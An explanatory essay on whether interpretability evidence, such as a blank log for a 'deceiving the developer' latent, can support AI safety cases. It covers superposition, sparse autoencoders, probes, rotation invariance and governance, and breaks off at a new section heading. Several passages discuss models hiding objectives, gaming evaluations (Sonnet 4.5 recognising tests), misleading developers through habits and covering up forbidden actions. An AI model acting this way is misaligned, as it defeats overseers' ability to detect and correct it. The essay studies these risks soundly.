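# Basis dependence in interpretability claims and what it means for safety cases

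## What a basis is, and what it means to say a model lacks a feature

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it processes text and try to match them to things people recognise, such as a language, a famous bridge or a false statement. Developers of language models can use these methods to look for signs of deception inside a model and, if they find none, treat that as evidence that the model is safe.

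Suppose a developer reports that no latent labelled "deceiving the developer" was active in its tests. A latent is one of the directions that an interpretability tool has learned. To judge the report, a reviewer needs to know which directions the developer used to read the model's internal state and where those directions came from, because the same state can look quite different along different directions. The set of directions used as coordinates is called a basis, and a finding that changes with the choice of basis is basis-dependent.

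### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. Each list is called an activation and can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) use GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 entries.

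Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer layer as two blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to the token's vector $h$. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. Because both blocks add to $h$ rather than replace it, a single running vector, called the residual stream, passes from the bottom of the network to the top, and every layer reads from it.

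Inside the MLP the arithmetic is, leaving out constants,

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, h).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the residual-stream vector into a new vector, and the function $g$ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result into an update to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the entries of $g$'s output, and call the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions".

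### One vector in two bases

Take an activation with only two entries, $(3, 4)$. Written this way, it is 3 steps along the horizontal axis and 4 along the vertical. Now turn the axes so that the first points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the second along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. To get the new coordinates, multiply entry by entry and add:

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5, \qquad -0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 = 0.$$

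In the new basis, the same arrow is $(5, 0)$. Its length is still 5, but its second coordinate has changed from 4 to 0. Someone who monitors only that coordinate will correctly report a strong signal in the old basis and none in the new one.

A change of basis of this kind is a rotation. The new coordinates are $Qh$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix ($Q^\top Q = I$). Rotations preserve all lengths and angles, and they can also leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a network of two linear layers, one can rotate the first layer's output and build the reverse rotation into the second without changing the final output. In an MLP, the function $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, which sets the neuron basis apart from other possible bases and makes it "privileged". Theory predicts no privileged basis in the residual stream, but *Privileged bases in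 the transformer residual stream* reports that this prediction fails in practice.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A more precise definition is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered limiting features to concepts that people understand, which would exclude anything a model has discovered and humans have not. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. The difficulty matters in practice when looking for deception, because a model may not divide up the subject the way the human word does.

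Most searches rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum

$$h = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + x_3 d_3 + \dots$$

A strength of zero means the feature is inactive. In the example above, if $(0.6, 0.8)$ were a feature's direction, the activation would consist only of that feature, at strength 5, and the original coordinates, 3 and 4, would each show part of it.

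The best-known example is from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a more recent example, a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023, along which true and false statements separate across many topics.

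Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, on which all do. They cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. One of their examples is the days of the week, which some models lay out on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. It is an empirical question whether a given model would represent "deceiving the developer" as a line, a circle or something messier, and researchers who search only along single directions are assuming it is a line.

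### Five features in two dimensions

One might expect a space with two dimensions to hold two features. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can store five there. Their toy model takes five feature strengths $x_1, \dots, x_5$, squeezes them into a two-dimensional activation $h$ by the sum above, and then tries to recover each one:

$$x_i' = \text{ReLU}(d_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Here $d_i \cdot h$ is the reading of the activation along direction $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant the network learns. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared recovery errors, giving more weight to errors on important features. The experimenters also controlled sparsity, which is how often each feature is zero.

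When the features are never zero, the network stores the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

This works because of the angles in a regular pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along its two neighbours, and about −0.81 along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. A slightly negative $b_i$ reduces the 0.31 readings, and the network lengthens its directions to compensate for what the bias subtracts from the true signal. Errors arise when features are active together. If two features 144 degrees apart are both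 active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction of the inactive feature between them, which gets a reading of 0.62, while the two active features get 0.19 each. The scheme is worthwhile only because sparse features are rarely active at the same time.

This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The overlap is severe in two dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. An ordinary basis has only as many directions as the space has dimensions, so no rotation of the axes in the toy model will give each of the five features its own axis, and listing all five takes more directions than a basis contains.

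### Who chooses the direction

In a neuron study, the architecture determines the directions. The researcher picks a neuron, runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that strongly activate the neuron and looks for what they have in common. Sometimes the passages have something clear in common, but not always. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition is one explanation for them.

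The direction a probe finds depends on the labelled examples used to train it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high on activations from one class and low on those from the other. The probe behind the truth direction was trained on statements that people had marked as true or false. To build a probe that detects when a model is deceiving the developer, someone must first collect cases in which a model did this and cases in which it did not.

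A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for training. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large list, the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

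$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + a_i),$$

where $e_i$ and $a_i$ are learned weights and a learned constant. The second half, the decoder, adds up the latents' directions $u_i$ in those proportions, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, u_i.$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over many activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert u_i \rVert.$$

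The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each latent's activation and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert u_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $u_i$ to match. In all three of the Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

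The penalty picks out particular directions. Reconstruction alone would not, because, as Yao and colleagues note, you can replace the directions with mixtures of themselves, adjust the amounts, and get the same sum. In the two-dimensional example, both sets of axes rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is $3 + 4 = 7$ along the original axes and $5 + 0 = 5$ along the rotated ones, so it favours the rotated axes.

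The latents in an SAE initially have only numbers. A latent becomes a named latent when a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a label for it. Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "features". Sharkey and colleagues note that "latent" is a common alternative, and it is the safer word here because it distinguishes an entry in the SAE's dictionary from a property of the model.

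Steering vectors come from a contrast between prompts. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to activations in order to change what the model does. Turner and colleagues made one from a single pair, subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". With that vector added, a model continuing the words "I hate you because" went on to declare its love. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead:

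$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right).$$

Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the behaviour in question ($h^+$) and one for its opposite ($h^-$). Adding the sycophancy vector led Llama 2 to praise a user's plan to eat dessert at every meal, and subtracting it led the model to raise nutritional objections. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still describes the method in the same form.

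A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are stored as lists with one number per dimension. Yao and colleagues describe the probe as a way of reading activations and the steering vector as a displacement of them. If we rescale the first coordinate so that its values double, the first entry of a steering vector must double to produce the same shift, while the first entry of a probe must halve to give the same score. A rotation changes both in the same way, which makes the difference easy to overlook.

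### Three claims behind "we found nothing"

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks a feature, or did not use it, based on a search that did not find it. This definition covers three different situations, all of which can occur in the toy model.

The model may have no such feature on any possible input. When the toy network's inputs are never zero, three of the five directions shrink to zero length, so no search could recover them. Any capable language model probably does have features for deception in general, since these models learn from human writing, which is full of lies. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The label "deceiving the developer" refers to the model's own conduct, which is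 narrower than deception in general.

The model may also have the feature, but the feature was inactive in the tests. In the pentagon network, each feature is zero on 90% of inputs, so ten random inputs have about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of never activating a given feature. The claim that the model lacks the feature then applies to the model on a particular set of inputs, and is little evidence about other kinds of input.

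The tool may also have no entry for the feature. If a researcher's dictionary has only four of the pentagon's five directions, the fifth feature can be fully active without any latent of that name appearing in the log. Real dictionaries have such gaps. Templeton and colleagues call their own dictionary incomplete, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to make a model safe by listing all its features. The gaps can depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text usually had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

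The developer's sentence, "No latent labelled 'deceiving the developer' was active", could be true in any of these cases. It is true if the dictionary contains such a latent and it stayed at zero, and also if the dictionary never contained one. The first question for the developer is whether a latent with that label exists, and the second is whether anyone has seen it activate.

### What a safety case is

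These distinctions start to matter when the developer's sentence becomes part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK first introduced safety cases formally for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies and regulators use them for the most capable AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

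Feakins and colleagues argue that in aviation, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. They think AI safety cases have lost this, because the ones they reviewed tend to present a system as safe on the grounds that the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. An absence claim has the same form, since it infers that a model lacks a feature from a failure to find it. AISI accepts failed searches as evidence, but only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable. Its example is a red team, a group hired to break a system's defences, whose failure counts as evidence only if the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed. For a search of a model's internals, the reasons would have to show that the tool had an entry for the feature, and that the tests would have activated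 the feature if the model had it.

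## The safety argument from a missing feature, and who relies on it

The developer in the running example looked for one feature and did not find it. A more ambitious plan is to list all of a model's features. If the list were complete, researchers could conclude that a feature missing from it was also missing from the model. Much interpretability research since 2022 has worked towards such a list, and the argument from a missing feature is strongest as part of this plan.

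### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition because they wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool for this.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explained why such confidence is hard to get any other way. Machine learning usually deals in averages over a distribution, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. "The model will never lie" is a claim about every input, including inputs unlike any the developer has tried:

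$$\text{for every input } x, \text{ the model does not lie on } x.$$

Nobody can check a model's behaviour one input at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. A list of features would be tiny by comparison, even if it were many times longer than the 34 million entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. If everything the model does is built from the features on the list, researchers can check the features instead of the inputs and still cover all of the model's behaviour, at least in some sense. They might also find a dangerous feature that nobody had thought to look for.

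Circuits link features to behaviour. A circuit is a group of features that are connected by the network's weights and together compute something. In a vision network, for example, detectors for snouts, fur and eyes feed into a detector for dog heads. Researchers who knew every feature could trace which ones feed into which, and might then be able to rule out certain types of circuit.

Elhage and colleagues noted that a complete list of a model's features would make it easy to say that the model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but added that this "isn't quite what we want", since a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. They suggested the subtler claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain specified circuits. The model may well have a feature for "deceiving the developer" and use it when reading a news story about a dishonest AI, so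 long as the feature plays no part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its own developer.

This claim is better than the one in the running example because it can hold even if the model represents deception, and because it concerns the weights, which don't change with the developer's prompts. It is also much harder to establish, since it requires a complete list of features and a map of their connections, and the developer has only a log of which latents were active.

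Superposition makes it hard to list all of a model's features. In a network with a privileged basis and no superposition, each feature would have its own neuron, so researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get a similar list for a real model. Researchers could train models without superposition, which would probably make them perform much worse. They could find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, which is what sparse autoencoders attempt. Or they could combine the two by training models with somewhat less superposition, so that the directions are easier to find. Looking for directions after training doesn't harm the model, but researchers can't tell when the list is complete, because nobody knows how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues thought the list might have to be a thousand or more times as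 long as the list of neurons.

In the small models studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that tend to occur together often get perpendicular directions, so an ordinary basis can describe the network well on a narrow range of inputs. But a safety claim has to hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it, and the paper calls local descriptions unlikely to support such a claim.

Olah objected to searching for deception directly because a researcher who starts from a hypothesis can easily find illusory support for it. For example, the layers just before a vision network's dog-head detector contain only detectors for the parts. A linear probe trained on those layers will still find a "dog detector", because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well. Working upwards from the parts is slower but makes this mistake less likely. Olah hoped that features would fall into families,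 such as one for "token X in language Y", which would make a list of millions of features manageable in the way that a large database is. He described the whole proposal as a "vague, highly speculative idea".

### The argument as numbered premises

The developer's report resembles this plan but is less ambitious. Drawing a conclusion about safety from the report requires an argument something like the following.

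1. The dictionary is complete. Every feature of the model has an entry.
2. The entries are unique and atomic. Any equally good search would have produced the same ones, and none of them breaks down into smaller features.
3. The labels are right. If the model has a feature for deceiving the developer, the entry for it carries that label.
4. The tests are broad enough. If the feature would ever be active in the intended use, it would have been active at some point in the tests.
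5. The behaviour needs the feature. The model cannot deceive the developer while the feature is inactive.
6. No latent labelled "deceiving the developer" was active in the tests.

Therefore, the model will not deceive the developer in the intended use.

The developer has observed only the sixth item. If the premises about the dictionary and its labels are also true, the feature was inactive throughout the tests. The premise about the tests extends this conclusion to the intended use. If the behaviour needs the feature, as another premise holds, then the model will not show the behaviour in that use.

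In disputes about SAEs, researchers often use the term "canonical units" for features that are unique, complete and atomic. A safety argument from a missing feature needs all three properties. If the dictionary is incomplete, it may lack a feature that the model has. If its entries are not unique, two dictionaries might reconstruct the model's activations equally well although only one has an entry for deceiving the developer, so the entry's absence from the other would not show that the model lacks the feature. If its entries are not atomic, one may hide a mixture of features that a different dictionary might separate. Experiments comparing dictionaries of different sizes are evidence against the idea that SAEs find canonical units.

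The argument needs all five premises. A reviewer who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the argument a 59% chance of being sound ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). The probability that the model is safe could be higher, because a model can be honest even if the dictionary is poor.

### Applying the premises to the developer's report

The developer will struggle to defend completeness. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who are only modestly famous, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature that rare would be active on fewer than 100 tokens in a sample of 100 million, which gives an SAE little to learn from. No one knows how rare a feature for deceiving the developer would be, but text in which an AI system deceives its developer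 is presumably uncommon.

A sensible developer would rely on the weaker premise that the list has an entry for this feature, rather than for every feature. The developer could support this by showing that the latent fires on known cases of deception, which is much easier than checking that the list is complete. However, this approach works only for dangers that someone has already thought of, so it loses one of the main advantages of a complete list.

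Even if the dictionary has an entry for deception, the model may split the concept across several features. Suppose it has no single feature for deceiving the developer and instead uses three others, for "the reader holds a false belief", "leaving something out" and "reporting on my own work". Each is harmless by itself, and any honest assistant would need all three. When they are active together, the model may be misleading its developer, but a log that tracks only the deception label will be blank.

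Labels can also mislead. In ordinary text, the passages behind the label "deceiving the developer" are likely to be stories and articles, so that latent might track the topic of AI deception, while whatever the model uses when it misleads its own developer is labelled something dull, such as "progress reports". Having a language model write the labels adds another risk. Olah was open to using AI to automate interpretability but worried about trusting a model to audit other models. He also thought that workarounds might make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

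If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, it may not activate the feature until the test is over, and running more tests of the same type would not help. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in 2025, described below.

The remaining premise is that the behaviour needs the feature. The main theoretical objection to feature enumeration is that a model could deceive someone without representing deception. This possibility sounds odd, so the premise is easy to overlook.

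### The strong feature hypothesis

The plan to list every feature and check each one seems to rely on both the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis and the idea that each feature's direction stands for a single concept that a person can understand in isolation. Critics call this combination the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a long enough list of labelled directions fully describes the model. Few researchers would defend the hypothesis explicitly, and some who doubt it work on SAEs themselves. These doubters object that the plan makes sense only if something close to the hypothesis is true.

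One objection is that concepts do not come in natural units. For example, "dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each combination such as "red circle", and miss the six features that the model uses. In the extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly but explain nothing. A dictionary's size is therefore not enough to show that it is complete.

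A second difficulty is that some features may have no meaning outside the computation. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a variable like this, nobody would work out its purpose by reading the passages on which it is most active. Such passages can also be misleading for more ordinary features. In small language models, some latents help a circuit track whether a noun is singular or plural, but their strongest examples suggest a narrower function. A label based on those examples would poorly describe what the circuit uses the latent for, even if it described the examples fairly.

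The strongest objection to the safety argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program may choose one move over another because the first did better in a long search through possible continuations. The program "knows" that the move is better, but it need not have an internal state that represents the reason. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though nothing in a bacterium represents that goal. A model might likewise mislead its developer through the combined effect of habits such as leaving failed attempts out of its summaries, wording its guesses confidently and agreeing with whatever the developer seems to expect. The developer would be deceived in any sense that matters for safety, but even a perfect dictionary of the model's features would have no entry for deception that the developer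 could monitor.

The best reply is that the safety argument needs the hypothesis to hold only for the behaviour in question, and that deliberate deception is unlikely to be just a habit. To deceive someone in an unfamiliar situation, a model has to track what is true and what the person believes, and choose words that keep the two from matching. It is hard to see how it could do this reliably without representing any of these things. Elhage and colleagues also give a general reason to expect such representations to be linear. A neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step, while information stored in a more complicated form would usually have to be decoded first.

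Some evidence supports this reply. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team is quite critical of SAEs but credits them with several discoveries, including representations of whether the model knows facts about a person or thing, a hidden goal that researchers managed to extract, and signs of planning ahead. These are close to what a model would need in order to deceive deliberately.

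The reply supports only the premise that deliberate deception involves some explicit feature. This is weaker than what the developer needs, because the feature might be "the developer has not seen the log file" rather than "deceiving the developer". The reply also doesn't cover misleading habits, so a safety case that relies on it has to state that the case covers only deliberate deception. Finally, the reply is more useful for detecting deception than for ruling it out. Detection requires only that some of the relevant features are explicit and that the tool finds one of them, whereas to rule deception out, the developer must know that the model cannot deceive without using the features on the list.

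### What developers have claimed

Feature enumeration began as an aspiration at Anthropic, where most of these ideas originated. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear how to show that a model will never deceive. Olah called feature enumeration a "north star" for the team's research and said there was a significant chance it would not work, and neither text certified a model as safe.

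In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case for ASL-4, a level of its safety policy meant for models more dangerous than any it had at the time. One relied on interpretability, another on controlling what a model can do, and the third on analysing the incentives a model had in training. All three were hypothetical exercises about future models and are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He was expressing a hope about the field rather than making a claim about any one system.

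Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising evaluations and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

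In this case, the internal evidence made the model look worse by undermining a reassuring result, and nobody inferred safety from the absence of a feature. The case also shows how the premise about the tests can fail. If someone had logged a deception latent during the original tests, it might have stayed inactive only because the model had detected that it was being tested.

The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 gives another reason to look inside models. It reports that Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, a finding Lindsey (2026) cites in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey also notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their thinking, developers who monitor them by reading what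 they write will miss more. This makes internal evidence more valuable but no more reliable, and showing that a model can reason silently is not evidence that it lacks a feature.

Google DeepMind's team has moved furthest from feature enumeration. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now pick a problem that matters for safety, find a task where they can measure success, and try the simplest methods first. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach", but they did not rule out its working with more time and did not think everyone should stop trying. Nanda gave the same account of the team's priorities in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

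The team's experience with SAEs bears directly on the argument. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable description of any activation, and judged progress mostly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active latents. In hindsight, they could not say what a better score meant, because perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to support a given conclusion. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false.

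The team then cut back its SAE research. They still think SAEs are powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, but where there is a clear target, they recommend building a dataset and studying it directly. "Deceiving the developer" is a very clear target, so by this advice the developer in the running example should have collected cases of the model deceiving and not deceiving its developer, and tested a detector on them, before drawing any conclusion from a dictionary. The team also warns that a lie detector responding only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark made of such thoughts but fail on strategic deception.

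Introducing an interview with Nanda in July 2025, Wiblin summarised the new ambition as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. On the simplest reading, that gives a tool an 81% chance of noticing a given concept at a given moment ($0.9 \times 0.9$). This would be excellent for many purposes, but for a claim that a concept is absent, much depends on whether the tool misses that concept occasionally or always. Repeated tests will soon reveal a concept that the tool detects nine times out of ten, but further testing with that tool won't reveal one of the 10% of concepts it never detects.

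Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside models but had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes investigating why models misbehaved in incidents, some of which involved cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

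No one in these documents relies on a missing feature alone to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic uses internal evidence as one of several lines of evidence, and the clearest published example of its influence is a case where it exposed a problem. Google DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing a complete list of features, which the strongest version of the argument requires. A developer who presented a blank log as sufficient proof of safety would be claiming more for the method than its creators do.

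### Why governance creates a demand for internal evidence

Even so, laws and policies increasingly call for the kind of conclusions that feature enumeration was meant to support. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) surveyed 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that such instruments increasingly presume evidence of properties like the absence of hidden objectives, while developers mostly supply evidence from behavioural tests.

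Their main argument against relying on those tests is short. A model that hides an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In terms of probability, if $H$ means that the model has a hidden objective and $R$ is the record of its behaviour in the tests, then perfect concealment means

$$P(R \mid H) = P(R \mid \text{not } H),$$

and seeing $R$ should not change anyone's estimate of $H$ at all. Real concealment may well be imperfect. If a model sometimes slips, a long clean record does count for something, and the argument is then weaker than the paper's title suggests. But it is hard to say how much the record counts for without knowing how often a deceptive model would slip.

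Seth and Sankarapu regard behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting bounds on bias and robustness. But they think evidence about the model's internals is necessary to rule out hidden objectives or deception.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it, or if its evidence is not the kind that supports its conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. The developer's report looks fragile on both counts. An outsider would need the model's activations and the dictionary to repeat the search, and the inference from a blank log to an honest model depends entirely on the five premises.

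Seth and Sankarapu's argument about behaviour also applies to the developer's log, which looks the same whether the feature is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. They accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. They consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it might replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile evidence from model internals. For instance, a probe may give the same result every time and still not track what matters.

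Seth and Sankarapu propose requiring three kinds of evidence that could fail in different ways. The developer would supply a probe, an experiment that alters or removes internal activations to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and a verifier would repeat the analyses in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, including any failure. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments on activations are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Running the full set on the largest models is still an aspiration. They would change their view if trials showed that the three together do no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones.

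Some safety researchers would avoid the question through AI control, which means designing the deployment so that risk stays low even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu see control as a complement. It bounds the risk as long as the safeguards around the model hold, but some legal requirements concern the model itself.

In the proposed trial, a developer may only submit claims of the form "The model reliably does this in that context", and the verifier must be able to decide, on examples the developer has not seen, whether the model did it. For example, a verifier could check the claim "The model accurately reports its failed tests when the developer asks about them" on cases where the right answer is known. The claim "The model has no feature for deceiving the developer" does not have the required form.

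## Rotating a model to test whether a neuron or coordinate has meaning

The developer in the running example could search without a dictionary by studying each entry of an activation separately, then report that none is related to deceiving the developer. This report is informative only if the individual entries are special in some way. In parts of a transformer they aren't, because you can rotate the coordinates and get a second model with different entries and exactly the same outputs. A claim about single entries can then be true of one model and false of the other.

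### Rotating the residual stream

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that, for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, a transformer can be rebuilt so that its residual-stream vector is $Qh$ wherever the original has $h$. The proof follows a vector through the network.

The model starts by looking up each token's vector in a table. The twin's table holds each vector multiplied by $Q$, so the twin's stream starts out rotated.

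Before a block reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector with $d$ entries, this is the same as multiplying by $\sqrt d$ and dividing by the length. Rotations preserve length, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qh) = \sqrt d\,\frac{Qh}{\lVert Qh \rVert} = Q\,\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h).$$

(Ashkboos and colleagues write activations as rows, which turns this into $\text{RMSNorm}(xQ) = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q$.)

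The block then reads the result through $W_{\text{in}}$. The twin uses $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ instead, and because $Q^\top Q = I$,

$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top)\,(Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)) = W_{\text{in}}\,\text{RMSNorm}(h).$$

Everything inside the block, including the function $g$, therefore works on the same numbers as in the original. The block writes its update $u$ through $W_{\text{out}}$, which the twin replaces with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The update becomes $Qu$, and since $Qh + Qu = Q(h+u)$, the stream stays rotated. After the last block, the unembedding matrix reads the stream and gives each possible next token a score. The twin multiplies this matrix by $Q^\top$, so the scores are unchanged. In general, the twin multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$.

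The rotation in the first section turned $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$. If we ignore the normalisation, a neuron with reading weights $(1, 2)$ receives $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 11$ in the original model. In the rotated model, its weights are $(2.2, 0.4)$ and it receives $2.2 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 11$. The neuron's input is the same in both models, although the second entry of the stream has changed from 4 to 0.

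Normalisation layers usually also multiply each entry by its own learned gain, a step that depends on the coordinates. To remove this dependence from the normalisation layer, we can fold the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating, replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}G$, where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. After both changes, the model computes the same function as before, and its normalisation layers are plain RMSNorm.

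Engineers rely on the fact that rotation alone doesn't change a model's output. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models so that the least important directions lined up with particular coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks, and any loss came from the deletion. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a way to run rotated models with 4-bit numbers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Anthropic researchers randomly rotated every matrix of a 200-million-parameter transformer. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

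### Why neurons are different

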